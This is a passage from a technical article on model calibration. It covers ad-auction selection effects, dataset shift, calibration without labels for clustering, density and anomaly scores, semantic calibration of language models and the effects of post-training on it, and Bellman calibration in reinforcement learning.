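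Somani and colleagues applied this analysis to Microsoft's search ads, where the score predicts whether an ad is relevant to the search under a fixed rubric, not whether someone will click on it. Ads that never appear can also get relevance labels, so the team could measure calibration at every stage. The table gives ECE in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
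|---|---|---|
| All candidates, at the model's output | 156 | 185 |
| Candidates that reach the auction, original score | 784 | 809 |
| Candidates that reach the auction, corrected score | 314 | 234 |
| Ads shown, original score | 633 | 711 |
| Ads shown, corrected score | 233 | 143 |

ECE rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although the model had not changed. The scores of ads that reached the auction were on average 7.3 percentage points too high in one region and 7.8 in the other. Residual shift contributed 7.5 and 7.0 points respectively, so recalibrating at the model's output would have corrected almost none of the error.

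The true increase may be larger than the measured one. Each measurement split 25,000 ads into 50 bins of 500. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores would have an expected ECE of about 140 basis points, so much of the 156 and 185 could be chance.

The remedy was an isotonic regression, fitted to about 500,000 labelled ads that had reached the auction in an earlier week and applied just before the auction. In a 20-day live test on 5% of searches, it cut ECE at that point by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Ad coverage, a measure of how often ads appear, fell by 3.1% and 9.2%. The click rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and quick returns from an ad, a sign of dissatisfaction, became 1.2% and 2.4% less frequent. Revenue, measured as RPM, did not change significantly in either region.

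Raising the system's fixed quality thresholds might have produced part of this benefit without recalibration. The correction lowers high scores, so more ads fall below the thresholds, and higher thresholds would have removed many of the same ads. The test doesn't separate the effect of removing these ads from the effect of better scores on the auction itself.

Somani and colleagues also simulated filters on two public datasets. A calibrated model predicted clicks, and a second model predicted another outcome, such as a purchase. The filter kept 10% of the items, favouring either high or low scores from the second model. When both models had the same features, the mean residual moved by less than 1 percentage point. When the second model had extra features, the mean residual moved by 6.8 to 7.7 points on the Criteo advertising data, and refitting on the remaining items cut ECE by 90% or more.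 On the KuaiRand video data, the extra features made little difference, and refitting cut ECE by at most 25%. Extra features in the filter can therefore cause serious miscalibration, but how much depends on what they reveal about the target.

### Recalibration that changes which ads appear

Refitting on the surviving items is complicated because the new scores can change which items survive. In *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) studied this problem at Google, where the scores predicted clicks and only ads that were shown could be clicked.

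In one of their examples, a model can't distinguish two ads and gives them the same predicted click rate. One has a true click rate of 0.7 and a bid of $4 per click, and the other has a true click rate of 0.1 and a bid of $2. The system shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least $1. If the prediction is 0.7, both ads appear and the observed click rate is 0.4. If the system then changes the prediction to 0.4, only the first ad appears, and the observed click rate is 0.7. Recalibration therefore alternates between 0.7 and 0.4 forever, and no prediction high enough for an ad to appear is calibrated for the ads shown.

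Recalibration can also settle on a bad answer. Take 21 ads with the same prediction, where showing an ad costs $1:

| Ads | Bid | True click rate | Value of showing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 0.5 | $0 |
| 10 | $1.90 | 1 | $0.90 |
| 10 | $1.80 | 0 | −$1 |

When the predicted click rate is 0.54, the system shows the first 11 ads, which produce a value of $9. Their observed click rate is 0.95, but if the prediction is raised to match, the system shows all 21 ads, and their click rate is 0.5. If the prediction is then lowered to 0.5, the system shows only the first ad. The prediction is now calibrated, so recalibrating no longer changes it, but the value has fallen to $0.

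These problems disappear if bids and search queries carry no information about click rates beyond what is already in the prediction. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that one set of predictions is then both calibrated and best for the auction. They consider the condition strong but realistic, since advertisers know less about click rates than the search engine does, and suggest testing it by randomly varying the mix of ads. Microsoft's relevance labels cover ads that lost the auction, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting regularly.

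*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies a wider form of the same circularity, in which publishing a prediction changes the outcome itself.

### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes another effect of selection, called maximization bias. Suppose two ads both have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model independently predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each with equal probability. The predictions for each ad are right on average. But the system picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 0.55.

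These scores were never calibrated, so this example is consistent with the rule that selection on the score preserves calibration. Ads scored 0.6 and ads scored 0.4 both have a click rate of 0.5, so a calibrated model would have scored them all 0.5. The two errors cancel until the system shows higher-scored ads more often, so the resulting bias of −0.05 is a composition shift.

The method that Fan and colleagues propose pulls each logit towards the average logit, keeping only a fraction λ of its distance from it:

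λ = 1 − (variance between training runs) / (variance between ads).

If every ad were like the two in the example, all the variation would be noise, so λ would be 0 and every prediction would become 0.5. The method requires training the model a second time to estimate the noise, but it doesn't slow down the live system or change the order of the ads. On Criteo data, predictions for the top 2% of ads were 3.2% too high without the method and 0.4% too low with it. Platt scaling alone left them 1.6% too high, and the two methods together left them 0.9% too high.

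Sato found that the same correction increased the error in almost all of his tests, because many top-ranked items' scores were already too low. With one recommendation model and isotonic regression, ECE for each user's top 20 videos was 0.080, and adding the correction raised it to 0.152. Fitting a separate calibrator to each group of five ranks reduced it to 0.012. That method measures the selected items' errors directly, whereas Fan and colleagues' method assumes that noise causes them.

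*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a possible cause other than noise, models that are consistently wrong about rare inputs. These errors barely affect a model's average accuracy, but a system that searches for the highest prediction can find them.

### When the population changes for other reasons

Dataset shift is a change in the data a model receives, which can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop starts selling in another country. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the true rate for each input stays the same. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

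Covariate shift acts like a filter that uses only the inputs. A model that gives the true probability for every input therefore stays calibrated, but a model that is calibrated only on average may not. If the two kinds of case, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, go from equally common to 80% and 20% of the population, the constant score of 0.5 should become 0.74. Weighting the old data by 1.6 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second gives this new score. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, reweighting works only if the true rates haven't changed and the old data include every kind of input in the new population.

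*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of classifiers' uncertainty under dataset shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated clouds, blur and sensor noise. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, but the models remained confident. ECE for the eight models pretrained on satellite and aerial photographs rose from 0.034 to 0.400. With temperature scaling fitted on clear images, it was still 0.403. A model's calibration on clear images did not help predict its calibration under cloud.

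A correction fitted on the old data can't fix an error that appears only in the new data. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), classifiers of blood-cell images were almost perfectly calibrated on the original images, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and changed little. On images from other scanners, that temperature reduced ECE only from 0.348 to 0.315. A temperature fitted with labels from the new scanners reduced ECE to about 0.07, and a small labelled sample from each scanner was enough for a good correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shift, a correction fitted on old data can even make calibration worse.

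Some precautions help even without labels from the new population. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, helped most. With these added, plain temperature scaling did as well as a method designed for dataset shift, though calibration on familiar images often got worse. Averaging several models' predictions also helped, and worked better when each model was calibrated first, without the textures.

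Another precaution is multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For every group and every interval of scores, the residuals of group members with scores in that interval must average zero. If a filter keeps exactly one of these groups, this requirement is the same as the zero-covariance condition, so the score stays calibrated for the items it keeps. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for covariate shift.

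Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe the version that Meta uses. Engineers list the features that matter, and boosted trees find the groups. The trees receive the model's score as an extra feature and correct it over several rounds, stopping when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. Across more than 120 of Meta's models, the method lowered ECE for 86% and log loss for 89%. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. But it can only correct for groups defined by features it receives, so a later filter that uses other information can still break the calibration.

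## What can calibration mean when training uses no labels?

Most of the corrections described so far depend on labelled data, such as emails marked as spam or ads with known clicks. Unsupervised learning trains models without labels. It has no single tradition of calibration, because it covers several kinds of model that score different things, and researchers have mostly worked on each kind separately. They usually still need outcomes or labels to check the scores.

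| Model | Score | Target | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering network | Probability of the likeliest cluster | Whether the item belongs to the matching class | Class labels |
| Density model | A percentile of the predicted distribution | Share of new values below it | New values, without labels |
| Anomaly detector | Probability that an item is an anomaly | Share of such items that are anomalies | Labelled anomalies |
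| Language model | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning | Whether that answer is right | An answer key |

### Matching clusters to classes

A clustering method sorts items, such as photographs, into groups by similarity. Simple methods like K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of K centres, give only the group. Many deep clustering networks also give each image a probability for every cluster, and the highest probability is the network's confidence. But a cluster has no name, so the confidence can't be right or wrong until someone decides which class each cluster stands for.

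Researchers match clusters to classes after training, using labels that the network never received. *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this with the Hungarian method, which finds the one-to-one matching that puts the most images in the right class.

| | Cats | Dogs | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
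| Cluster 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Cats are the most common class in both clusters 1 and 2, so assigning each cluster its most common class would leave no cluster for dogs. The best one-to-one matching assigns cluster 2 to dogs, which puts 30 + 15 + 20 = 65 of the 100 images in the right class. If the network's average confidence is 0.9, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

The 20 cats in cluster 2 count as errors even though they are the largest group there. A clustering can only be calibrated relative to a particular set of labels, so the same network would have a different calibration error if the labels were "indoor" and "outdoor" instead of animals.

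### Why pseudo-labels cause overconfidence

Many deep clustering networks train on pseudo-labels, which are the network's own confident guesses treated as true labels. Suppose a network puts similar images in one cluster and is right about 70% of them. Training on the true labels with log loss would move the probability it assigns to that cluster towards 0.7. The pseudo-labels always match the network's guess, so the loss is lowest at a probability of 1. Log loss is still a proper loss, but its target is now the network's guess instead of the true class.

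Park and colleagues point out that early mistakes also build up, because once an uncertain image has joined the wrong cluster, later training treats it as a correct example. Their remedy treats a finished clustering as a dataset with some wrong labels. It keeps the labels that look credible, softens them so that training no longer pushes predictions toward full certainty, and trains two networks that correct each other's labels. Applying this to the clustering method SCAN lowered ECE on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and raised accuracy from 81.4% to 86.7%.

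### A network with two heads

Temperature scaling is a simpler correction, but it needs labelled held-out data. In *Towards Calibrated Deep Clustering Network*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed a network that calibrates itself without labels. It has two output parts, called heads, that share image features. The clustering head learns from pseudo-labels, and the calibration head estimates how reliable the clustering head's predictions are.

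The calibration head relies on differences between the clustering head's predictions for similar images. K-means first divides the images into many small groups with similar features. The method averages the clustering head's probabilities within each group and trains the calibration head to output that average for every image in the group.

Suppose the clustering head gives four similar images probabilities of 0.65, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.25 for the first of two clusters. Its average confidence is 0.70, because the last two images each have a probability of 0.75 for the second cluster. The average probabilities for the two clusters are 0.45 and 0.55, so the calibration head's confidence is 0.55. If all four images had a probability of 0.97 for the same cluster, averaging would leave the confidence at 0.97.

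The calibrated confidence then determines how many pseudo-labels the clustering head receives. In a batch of 1,000 images with ten clusters, a cluster with an average confidence of 0.8 supplies its 80 most confident images. Earlier methods used a fixed threshold, which admitted more and more wrong labels as the network's confidence grew.

The table compares the two heads with the final versions of SCAN and SPICE, two earlier methods that use pseudo-labels. All figures are percentages.

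| Dataset | SCAN ECE | SPICE ECE | Clustering head ECE | Calibration head ECE | Calibration head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-20 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 28.0 | 4.9 | 61.7 |
| STL-10 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet-10 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 19.5 | 32.5 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 79.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.8 | – | 37.8 | 11.0 | 33.9 |

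The calibration head's ECE is about one-eighth to one-half of SCAN's. The network's two heads are almost equally accurate, so the difference in ECE between them comes from their confidence. Keeping the heads separate matters because training a single head on both losses raised ECE on CIFAR-20 from 4.9% to 21.2%.

Another result supports the explanation that pseudo-labels cause the overconfidence. After Jia and colleagues initialized the network's weights with K-means, its ECE on CIFAR-20 was only 5.2%, but the clustering head's ECE had risen to 28.0% by the end of training. The evidence from other methods is more mixed. CC, which doesn't use pseudo-labels, had an ECE of 29.7% on CIFAR-20, which was lower than SCAN's, and 11.9% on STL-10, which was higher.

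The calibration head can't detect the error when the network confidently puts a whole group of similar images in the wrong cluster, because their predictions all agree and their confidence stays high. Jia and colleagues prove that the calibration head lowers ECE, but their proof excludes underconfident networks, which they consider unlikely. The number of small groups ranged from 40 to 1,000 depending on the dataset, and without labels a user would have no direct way to tell which number works best. The number of clusters must also be known in advance.

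### Density models and the probability integral transform

A density model gives a probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. The standard check is the probability integral transform, which replaces each observed value y with

u = F(y),

where F(y) is the probability that the model gave to values no higher than y. If the distributions are right and continuous, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, 10% of values should fall below the model's 10th percentile and 50% below its median.

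Suppose a model forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A temperature of 22 °C gives u = 0.84, and 17 °C gives u = 0.07. If the mean is right but the real standard deviation is 4 °C, 26% of temperatures fall below the forecast's 10th percentile and another 26% above its 90th. The range that should contain 80% of temperatures contains only 48%. A histogram of u is high at both ends because the forecasts are too narrow. If the real standard deviation is instead 1 °C, only about 0.5% of temperatures fall in each of these tails, and the histogram has a hump in the middle because the forecasts are too wide.

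This is a form of ordinary calibration. Every day, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the yes/no event "the temperature will be below my 10th percentile", and it passes the check if the event happens on 10% of days. As with other forms of calibration, a forecaster who gives the long-run distribution every day also passes.

This check needs no labels, because the new values are the outcomes. For a model of several quantities, one can apply the transform to the first, then to the second given the first, and so on.

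### Turning outlier scores into probabilities

An anomaly detector gives each item an outlier score, such as its distance from its nearest neighbours or minus the logarithm of its density. Higher scores mean more unusual items, but a score of 3.7 has no meaning on its own. There are two quite different ways to turn a score into a probability.

The first gives a p-value, which compares the new item with n held-out items known to be normal:

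p = (1 + number of normal items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 9 out of 999 normal items score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the new item is also normal and comes from the same population, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or lower is at most 1%. The p-value is therefore a reliable false-alarm rate, and calculating it requires no examples of anomalies.

A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the item has a 99% chance of being an anomaly, because that chance also depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal items and 90% of anomalies. If one item in 1,000 is an anomaly, then out of 100,000 items the detector flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 999 of the 99,900 normal items, so only 8% of the flagged items are anomalies. If one item in ten is an anomaly, 91% of the items flagged by the same detector at the same threshold are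 anomalies.

The second approach estimates the probability of an anomaly directly. One method, which Jing Gao and Pang-Ning Tan proposed in 2006, assumes that the scores are a mixture of two distributions, one for normal items and one for anomalies. It fits both distributions and the share π of anomalies to the unlabelled scores. An item with score s then has an anomaly probability of

π f₁(s) / (π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)),

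where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the scores for anomalies and normal items. With π = 0.01, f₁(s) = 0.2 and f₀(s) = 0.001, the probability is 0.67. With π = 0.001 it is 0.17. The result depends on whether the assumed shapes are right and whether the high scores really come from anomalies.

A cruder method rescales the scores by their mean and standard deviation, so that a score two standard deviations above the mean becomes about 0.95. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2% of items get at least 0.95 even when the data contain no anomalies. The rescaled scores make different detectors easier to compare, but they need not match the frequency of anomalies. Checking whether they do requires labelled anomalies, and with enough of them one can use Platt scaling or isotonic regression instead.

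### Next-token calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Nobody labels the text, but each token serves as the outcome for the prediction before it, so pretraining in effect trains a classifier with log loss. A base model is next-token calibrated if tokens that it gives a probability of 0.3 come next 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

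On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token such as A or B, so its probability can serve as the model's confidence. In two early studies of this confidence, Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and Zhu and colleagues' *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), larger base models tended to be better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao note in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) that this worked better when the prompt included more examples.

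Correctness is only one possible target for a language model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish four kinds of miscalibration:

- The model's outputs may not follow a distribution that the prompt asks for. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Llama-2-13B-chat gave the number 5 a probability of over 60%.
- Its confidence may not match how often it is right.
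- Its answers may cover too little of the range of valid responses, as when its stories all have similar plots.
- Its estimate of its own abilities may be wrong, so that an AI agent looks up facts it could have recalled or fails to look up facts it needs.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time but fail to produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate the coin.

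### Grouping answers by meaning

Confidence is harder to define for open-ended answers. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model gives each string its own probability. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) adds that the number of possible answers is unlimited and that commercial services often don't reveal their models' probabilities.

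Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, solve this by asking a model the same question 50 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second language model reduces each response to a short answer and groups answers with the same meaning. For most mathematical questions, a simple program extracts the final number instead. If 30 answers are Canberra, 15 are Sydney and 5 are Melbourne, the model's semantic confidence is 0.6, the share of the largest group.

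The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 0.6, the most common answer is right 60% of the time. This is top-class calibration with meanings as the classes. Checking it requires an answer key. The confidence for each question is also an estimate, and with 50 samples, a confidence of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07.

### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

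Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so there is no obvious reason for semantic confidence to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on local loss optimality, the condition that no simple adjustment to a model's outputs would lower its loss. Their argument has three steps, and only the first is fully proved.

**Calibration and loss.** Suppose the most common answer has a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response in that answer's group by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities lowers the confidence to 0.6 without changing the relative probabilities of different wordings within the group. This lowers the average log loss by 0.023 nats per answer. As with classifiers, the model is perfectly calibrated on the groups exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues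 prove this for any way of grouping the answers.

The second step assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Proofs of this exist only for idealized training, not for real language models.

**The adjustment is easy to learn.** A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over its next-token probabilities. Let c be the factor for responses in the largest group, here 0.643, and let g be the probability that the response will end up in that group if it continues with a given token. The model must multiply that token's probability by

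1 + (c − 1)g

and then rescale. "Canberra" has a g of nearly 1, so its factor is about 0.643, while "Sydney" has a g of nearly 0 and a factor of about 1. An opening like "The" may leave g at 0.7, in which case its probability doesn't change after rescaling. The adjustment is therefore simple if the model can predict, at each point in a response, which answer it will eventually give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could then compute the new probabilities, but not that training would learn to do so.

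The argument predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they can predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone, even if they can't identify the right answer. Calibration should fail for chain-of-thought responses, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Calibration also needn't hold after training with anything other than a proper loss.

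### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two datasets of mathematical questions and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a few words or a full sentence. The base models' calibration did not improve with size or accuracy, unlike in the earlier work on multiple-choice questions.

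Chain-of-thought reasoning broke this calibration on mathematical questions by making base models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the others make various mistakes, the confidence is only 0.6, but the most common answer is right. Choosing the most common answer is in effect a vote, which can be much more accurate than a single sample.

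To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation within one family of models on one set of school mathematics problems.

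The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. If most of the text on a subject repeats a popular misconception, a base model can match the text and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers train base models further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, which uses the same log loss as pretraining. Developers often then use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one was preferred over the other.

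*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
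| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE about equal to its error rate, as it would if it gave every answer a confidence of 1. On average, ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points, 13.1 from the tuning itself and 2.7 from formatting the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

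The conversation format matters more when the model rates an answer explicitly. Across three ways of asking, the tuned models' average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence. Many reasoning models train on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions for which the answer is A, 60% of the time, and questions for which it is B. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

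0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. The reward encourages certainty just as the absolute difference does for a yes/no forecast.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. The model's average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Splitting the probability between two correct responses earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so Ma and colleagues go too far in claiming that every policy with the highest reward puts all its probability on a single response.

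DPO uses a log loss, but it trains the model to predict which response was preferred, not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were much better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

Effects are smaller and less consistent in studies that start from models with earlier post-training. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, three kinds of further training on the same seven tasks. AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

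| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, although the paper's abstract describes them as degrading the reliability of the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. That could explain nearly all of GRPO's improvement, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but it explains less of DPO's. DPO did make confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The large gain from supervised fine-tuning comes partly from its training data, which included examples of the model judging its own answers on the same tasks.

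*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also reports a small effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 confident errors on 22,267 questions, and one round of DPO on 3,000 pairs increased that number to 1,641. SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version, increased it to 1,687.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a plain correctness reward. Average ECE barely changed, going from 0.173 to 0.186, from 0.259 to 0.258 and from 0.201 to 0.206. Their confidence score is e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution of answers across groups. If three groups contain 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers, this score is 0.41, while semantic confidence as Nakkiran and colleagues define it is 0.6, so ECEs from the two studies aren't comparable.

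These results suggest that post-training as a whole often makes models much more overconfident, but they don't show that every additional round of reinforcement learning or DPO makes calibration worse.

### Restoring calibration after post-training

Several methods change the reward. Yu and colleagues also reward right answers for agreeing with the other sampled answers and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. This lowered the three models' average ECE to between 0.108 and 0.130. Ma and colleagues have the model state its confidence after its reasoning and reward the two parts separately. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) explains that the plain reward can't do this by itself because almost all the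 starting model's responses already had high confidence, so reinforcement learning had almost no low-confidence ones to favour.

These rewards all require knowing the right answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead targets the probability that a model will give the same answer again. This requires no answer key, because a second sample from the model shows whether the two answers agree. But if a model repeats its answers 90% of the time and is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated to its consistency but overstates its probability of being right by 30 points.

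## When is a value estimate in reinforcement learning calibrated?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by acting. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a next state S′. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

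A value function V^π(s) gives the average return from state s under the policy π. A Q-function Q^π(s, a) gives the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Agents usually have to estimate both functions, and these estimates are scores whose natural target is the return.

Returns are slow to collect and vary a lot, so most methods use a shortcut. The return from a state is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state, which means that true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

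V^π(s) = E_π[R + γV^π(S′) | s].

The Bellman target for an estimate v is R + γv(S′). It needs only one step of data, but it depends on v, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it.

### Bellman calibration

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a value estimate v Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E_π[R + γv(S′) | v(S)].

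A value estimate is calibrated if, among all states with the same estimated value, the average Bellman target equals that value. If γ is 0, this is ordinary calibration with the reward as the target. The Bellman equation requires the average target to equal the estimated value in each state separately, which is much harder to check because an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two equally common states each lead only back to themselves. One gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the other 1.5. Take an estimate of 10 for both. The Bellman targets are 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 and 1.5 + 9 = 10.5, which average 10, so the estimate is Bellman calibrated, although the true values are 5 and 15.

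This estimate is right on average, but Bellman calibration doesn't guarantee that. For example, a third state might give no reward and always lead to the worse of the other two. If its estimated value is 9, the estimate is still Bellman calibrated, because the Bellman target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and no other state has that estimated value. But the state's true value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An estimate of 4.5 would match the average return but wouldn't be Bellman calibrated. So an estimate can match Bellman targets on average without matching returns on average, or the reverse, although the true value function matches both.

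### From calibration error to value error

van der Laan and Kallus measure Bellman calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between each estimate and the average Bellman target of the states that share it. They prove that

value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The value error is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true values. The refinement error is the value error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the estimates. C is 1 if the mix of states stays the same as the agent acts, and larger if the agent drifts towards states that are rare in the data.

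For the two looping states, C is 1, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is 5, so the bound is 50. The actual value error is 5, so the bound can be very loose.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is still needed, because a small Bellman calibration error can hide a large error in the values. If the estimate valued both states at 8, their average Bellman target would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The calibration error would be 0.2, but the values would be 2 too low on average. This is because the same gap recurs at every later step, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted gaps add up to ten times the first one. With γ = 0.99, they would add up to a hundred times the first one.

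### Using data from a different policy

People often want to know the value of a policy that nobody has tried. A hospital might want to assess a new treatment rule using records of how doctors treated past patients. The actions in the records come from the old policy, called the behaviour policy b, so a plain average of the recorded Bellman targets would describe the wrong policy. van der Laan and Kallus use a doubly robust target instead:

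Ŷ = Σₐ π(a | S) q̂(S, a) + ŵ(A | S) × (R + γv(S′) − q̂(S, A)).

Here q̂ is a model's prediction of the Bellman target after each action, and ŵ is an estimate of the ratio π/b for the action taken. The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second term corrects that prediction using the observed outcome.

Suppose the new policy goes left 80% of the time in some state, and the old one went left 50% of the time. The correct ratios are 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right. If the Bellman target is 10 after going left and 5 after going right, the correct average for the new policy is 9. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 8 for both actions, so the first term is 8. The corrections are 1.6 × (10 − 8) = 3.2 after left and 0.4 × (5 − 8) = −1.2 after right. They average 1, because the records contain both actions equally often, and the total is 9, which matches the correct average.

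If the model is right and the ratios are wrong, the corrections average 0 and the total is again 9. The method fails only when both are wrong. For example, with the same bad model and ratios of 1 for both actions, the total is 7.5 instead of 9.

When the calibration error is estimated from these targets, chance alone produces gaps, as it does with ECE. The remedy is to multiply each case's gap by the gap that a curve fitted to the other cases predicts for it. The chance errors in the two gaps are independent, so they tend to cancel instead of adding up.

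### Recalibrating the values repeatedly

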